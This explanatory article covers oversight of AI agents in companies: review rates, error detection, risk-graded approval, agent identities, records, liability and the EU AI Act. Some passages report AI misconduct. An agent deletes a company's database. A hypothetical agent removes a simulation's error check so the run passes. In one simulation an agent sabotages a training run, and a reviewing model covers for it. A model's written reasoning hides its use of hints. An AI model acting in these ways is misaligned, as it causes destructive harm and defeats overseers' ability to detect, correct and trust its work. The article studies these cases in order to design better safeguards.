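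Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made by customers' own agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, including 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The figures may also miss some human involvement, because Anthropic can't see reviews done later in a customer's own systems.

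At the 0.8% rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would need approval for only about eight of them, if the company could identify those eight in advance. But software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can undo most edits to code. An agent that answers customers' emails routinely takes actions that can't be undone.

This kind of study can show what people chose to do, but not whether they read a request before approving it or whether automatic approval led to more accidents.

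### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the end. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

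| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that for every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 of them had none, or nine times as many. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were commenting on more code than before, but they couldn't keep up with the amount that the AI tools produced. (The totals are approximate, because the shares and the volume may not start from exactly the same months.)

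The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or people's comments may never have prevented many serious faults. Any harm may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, so the evidence that the tools increased output is fairly good. The evidence on review is weaker because it comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI. Late in the study, that company began sending some changes through automatic approval, so some of the decline in human review was intentional. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests that people had made with AI had no explicit review.

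### How many errors reviewers catch

According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of the permissions that Anthropic's coding agent requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 93% of the requests were harmless, they could have judged every one correctly. To measure how often people approve harmful requests, researchers have to plant some and count the approvals.

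In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in budgets and job descriptions, then gave 813 finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents. They told one group of managers that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, a second group that an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. The documents were the same in all three groups.

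On average, the managers caught about 41% of the errors, whether or not they thought an AI had written the drafts. This is evidence of weak review in general, not of misplaced trust in AI. Managers might review a real budget more carefully, though many would spend less than four minutes on it.

In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 90% of the 20 errors in 1,000 refunds. If she catches only 41%, about 12 errors get past her, compared with 20 if the company removes her. Such a reviewer protects a company much less than it might think, so the company also loses much less protection if it removes her.

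People can also be too ready to accept what AI suggests. In an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead experts, but it can't show how large the effect would be for somebody approving invoices.

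### Does calling an agent an "employee" make people careless?

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (May 2026) reported the consulting firm's study of more than 1,200 managers, in which those who thought of AI as an employee found 18% fewer errors. Rogelberg (2026) covered the same study for Fortune in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, under a headline that described human workers as "sloppier and lazier".

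The study is the ALEX-3 experiment, which Wiles ran with researchers from BCG. It involved 813 managers, and the figure of more than 1,200 refers to an earlier survey. Across all 813, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to how many errors the managers found.

The effect appeared only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In that group, managers who believed an AI employee had written the drafts caught about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% for those who believed they had used an AI tool. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. BCG's summary gives both responsibility figures but doesn't mention that they come from this subgroup.

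About 23% of the managers in the survey worked at such companies. If the share was similar in the experiment, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each version of the story. These companies also chose to put agents on their charts, so they may differ from others in ways that affect review. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' use of AI did not explain the result.

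Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that people were "passing the buck", because managers in the subgroup asked for a second reviewer more often. But the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking when they had caught most. Managers in the subgroup made this decision correctly about 17 percentage points more often when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts. Many of the extra requests were therefore sensible, because these managers had missed a lot of errors.

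These figures come from a March 2026 draft. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the paper came out in July with a different subtitle, and its numbers may have changed.

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends the opposite, advising companies to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. It also says people should remain responsible for oversight, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company can define an agent's role without giving it a human name or a place on the organisation chart. The evidence against calling agents employees is limited, but companies lose almost nothing by dropping the label.

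### Approval graded by risk

If people can't check everything carefully, a company has to decide what deserves their attention. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary finance agent, Heath Ledger, that matches invoices to orders and schedules payments but can't release money without a manager's approval. A company could extend that idea to four levels (the £1,000 limit is made up):

| Level | What the finance agent may do | Reason |
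|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Read invoices, match them to orders, ask a colleague for a missing order number | Mistakes are cheap and easy to correct |
| Act and report | Schedule a matching invoice under £1,000 from a known supplier for Friday's payments | An employee can remove it before Friday |
| Ask first | Pay a new supplier, a larger sum, or an invoice that doesn't match its order | The company may not get the money back |
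| Never | Change a supplier's bank details, raise its own limits, delete payment records | These actions would help a fraudster or disable the company's controls |

Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a day, and a manager has two hours to check them. If she must approve all 400, she has 18 seconds for each. If only 20 need her approval, she has six minutes for each, which is enough to open the order and phone the supplier.

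The payment software, not the agent, should enforce these approval levels. They don't catch an ordinary-looking error on a small invoice, so somebody still has to check a sample of the payments that went through without approval.

Some coding tools already grade actions automatically. Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, lets many commands run because they are on an approved list or inside a sandbox. An AI classifier judges actions that need more thought and blocks around 4% of those it examines. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, so Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't show whether the system stops dangerous actions.

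Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but evidence from the software company that He and colleagues describe supports its argument. Reviewers there had twice as much to check, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. Requiring approval only for the few irreversible actions would be much easier to defend.

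### An owner and an identity for each agent

Every agent needs a named owner, an employee who decides what it may do, checks its records and can switch it off. But BSI, Britain's national standards body, found limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for their AI.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists at large companies. Nearly all wanted a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. Some companies have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees with no technical training. Ten interviews are enough to identify problems but too few to show how common they are. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

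An owner also needs enough time and authority to supervise the agent. A manager who has to approve an invoice every 18 seconds, and can't stop the agent without asking another department, has little control over it but can still be blamed for its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Naming an owner doesn't usually transfer the company's liability to that person. An outsider will normally sue the company, which has more money.

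Each agent should also have its own account. Agents often run under the account of the employee who created them, so they inherit all of that employee's access, and the records attribute their actions to the employee. One of the specialists, who works in healthcare, said that if an employee who can open patients' files shares her agent, a colleague who isn't allowed to see those files can ask the agent for the information.

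With a separate account, the company can tell the agent's actions from the employee's and cancel the agent's access without locking her out. To fix the healthcare problem, the company also has to give the new account less access than its creator has, and check whether the person asking is entitled to the answer.

### Records that help both sides

When an agent's action harms someone, the company needs to reconstruct four things:

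| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's request, the standing instructions and everything the agent read | Whether somebody asked for the action, and who |
| Access | The agent's account and its permissions at that moment | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Action | Each tool call, with its details, time and result | What the agent did |
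| Approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | Whether anyone really checked it |

Suppose an agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, and the customer sues for negligence. The records might show that the company had restricted the agent's access, and that an employee spent four minutes examining the email before approving it. That would help the company argue that it took reasonable care. They could instead show that the employee had approved 600 emails in an hour, which would help the customer.

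A company can't keep only the records of its agents' work that help its case. Courts can order it to hand over relevant records, and deleting them once a lawsuit looks likely can lead to penalties. Keeping no records is also risky, because the company would struggle to prove that it had been careful.

Many agents also write down their reasoning as they work. The specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed value these records highly, and one called them a "gold-mine" for finding faults. The records help show where to look, but they don't prove why the agent acted. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. That model is old now, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often, but a party that relies on an agent's reasoning in court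 should expect the objection that it may not show why the agent acted.

Running the task again with one thing changed gives better evidence. Suppose the agent sends the file to the stranger in 40 of 50 attempts when it has read a particular email, and in none of 50 when it hasn't. The email was then very probably the cause. The company can run this test only if it kept everything the agent had read and the same version of the model is still available.

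### Does the company's liability restrain the agent?

An employee tempted to take a shortcut knows she could be fired for it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that nothing comparable restrains an agent, which has no career to lose. If the agent causes harm, the company pays afterwards, but the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't affect the model's choice of action.

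DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by accepting larger errors or by removing the check that reveals the problem. A scientist who knowingly did either would risk her reputation, while the agent would only have completed its task.

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to restrict the agent's access and require approvals. Similarly, nobody tries to hold an aircraft's autopilot accountable, because the manufacturer and the airline have good reason to make it safe. DeBardeleben accepts much of this argument that the company's liability is enough, but adds that liability prevents harm only if the company turns it into controls that work before the agent acts.

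The reply seems right about who should pay. DeBardeleben's argument is more useful as a warning that a company replacing an employee with an agent has to build a substitute for the employee's concern about her job. Liability gives the company a reason to pay for one only if it expects that victims could prove their case, which is often difficult.

DeBardeleben mainly recommends that whatever proposes an action shouldn't be the only thing that approves and audits it. A second AI model is a cheaper reviewer than a person, but the two models may fail in the same way. In one of Anthropic's simulations, an agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and a second AI model that reviewed the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. The software company that He and colleagues studied, where AI reviews 84% of changes, should therefore use a reviewing model that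 comes from a different developer and sees different information, though models trained on similar data can still share blind spots.

### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for companies that use high-risk AI systems. Most office agents aren't high-risk. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't, but an agent generally is if it screens job applicants, evaluates employees or decides whether a person is creditworthy.

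Under Article 26, a company that deploys a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how it works, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it seems to present a serious risk
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as the company controls them, for at least six months
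- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, override or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

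These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

The requirement that overseers have authority and support is probably the most demanding, because a company can't meet it just by naming someone. A company would struggle to argue that an employee who has 18 seconds for each job applicant provides adequate oversight. The minimum for logs is much less demanding. A company that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the Act, but claimants often have several years to sue, and by then it may have no records to use as evidence.
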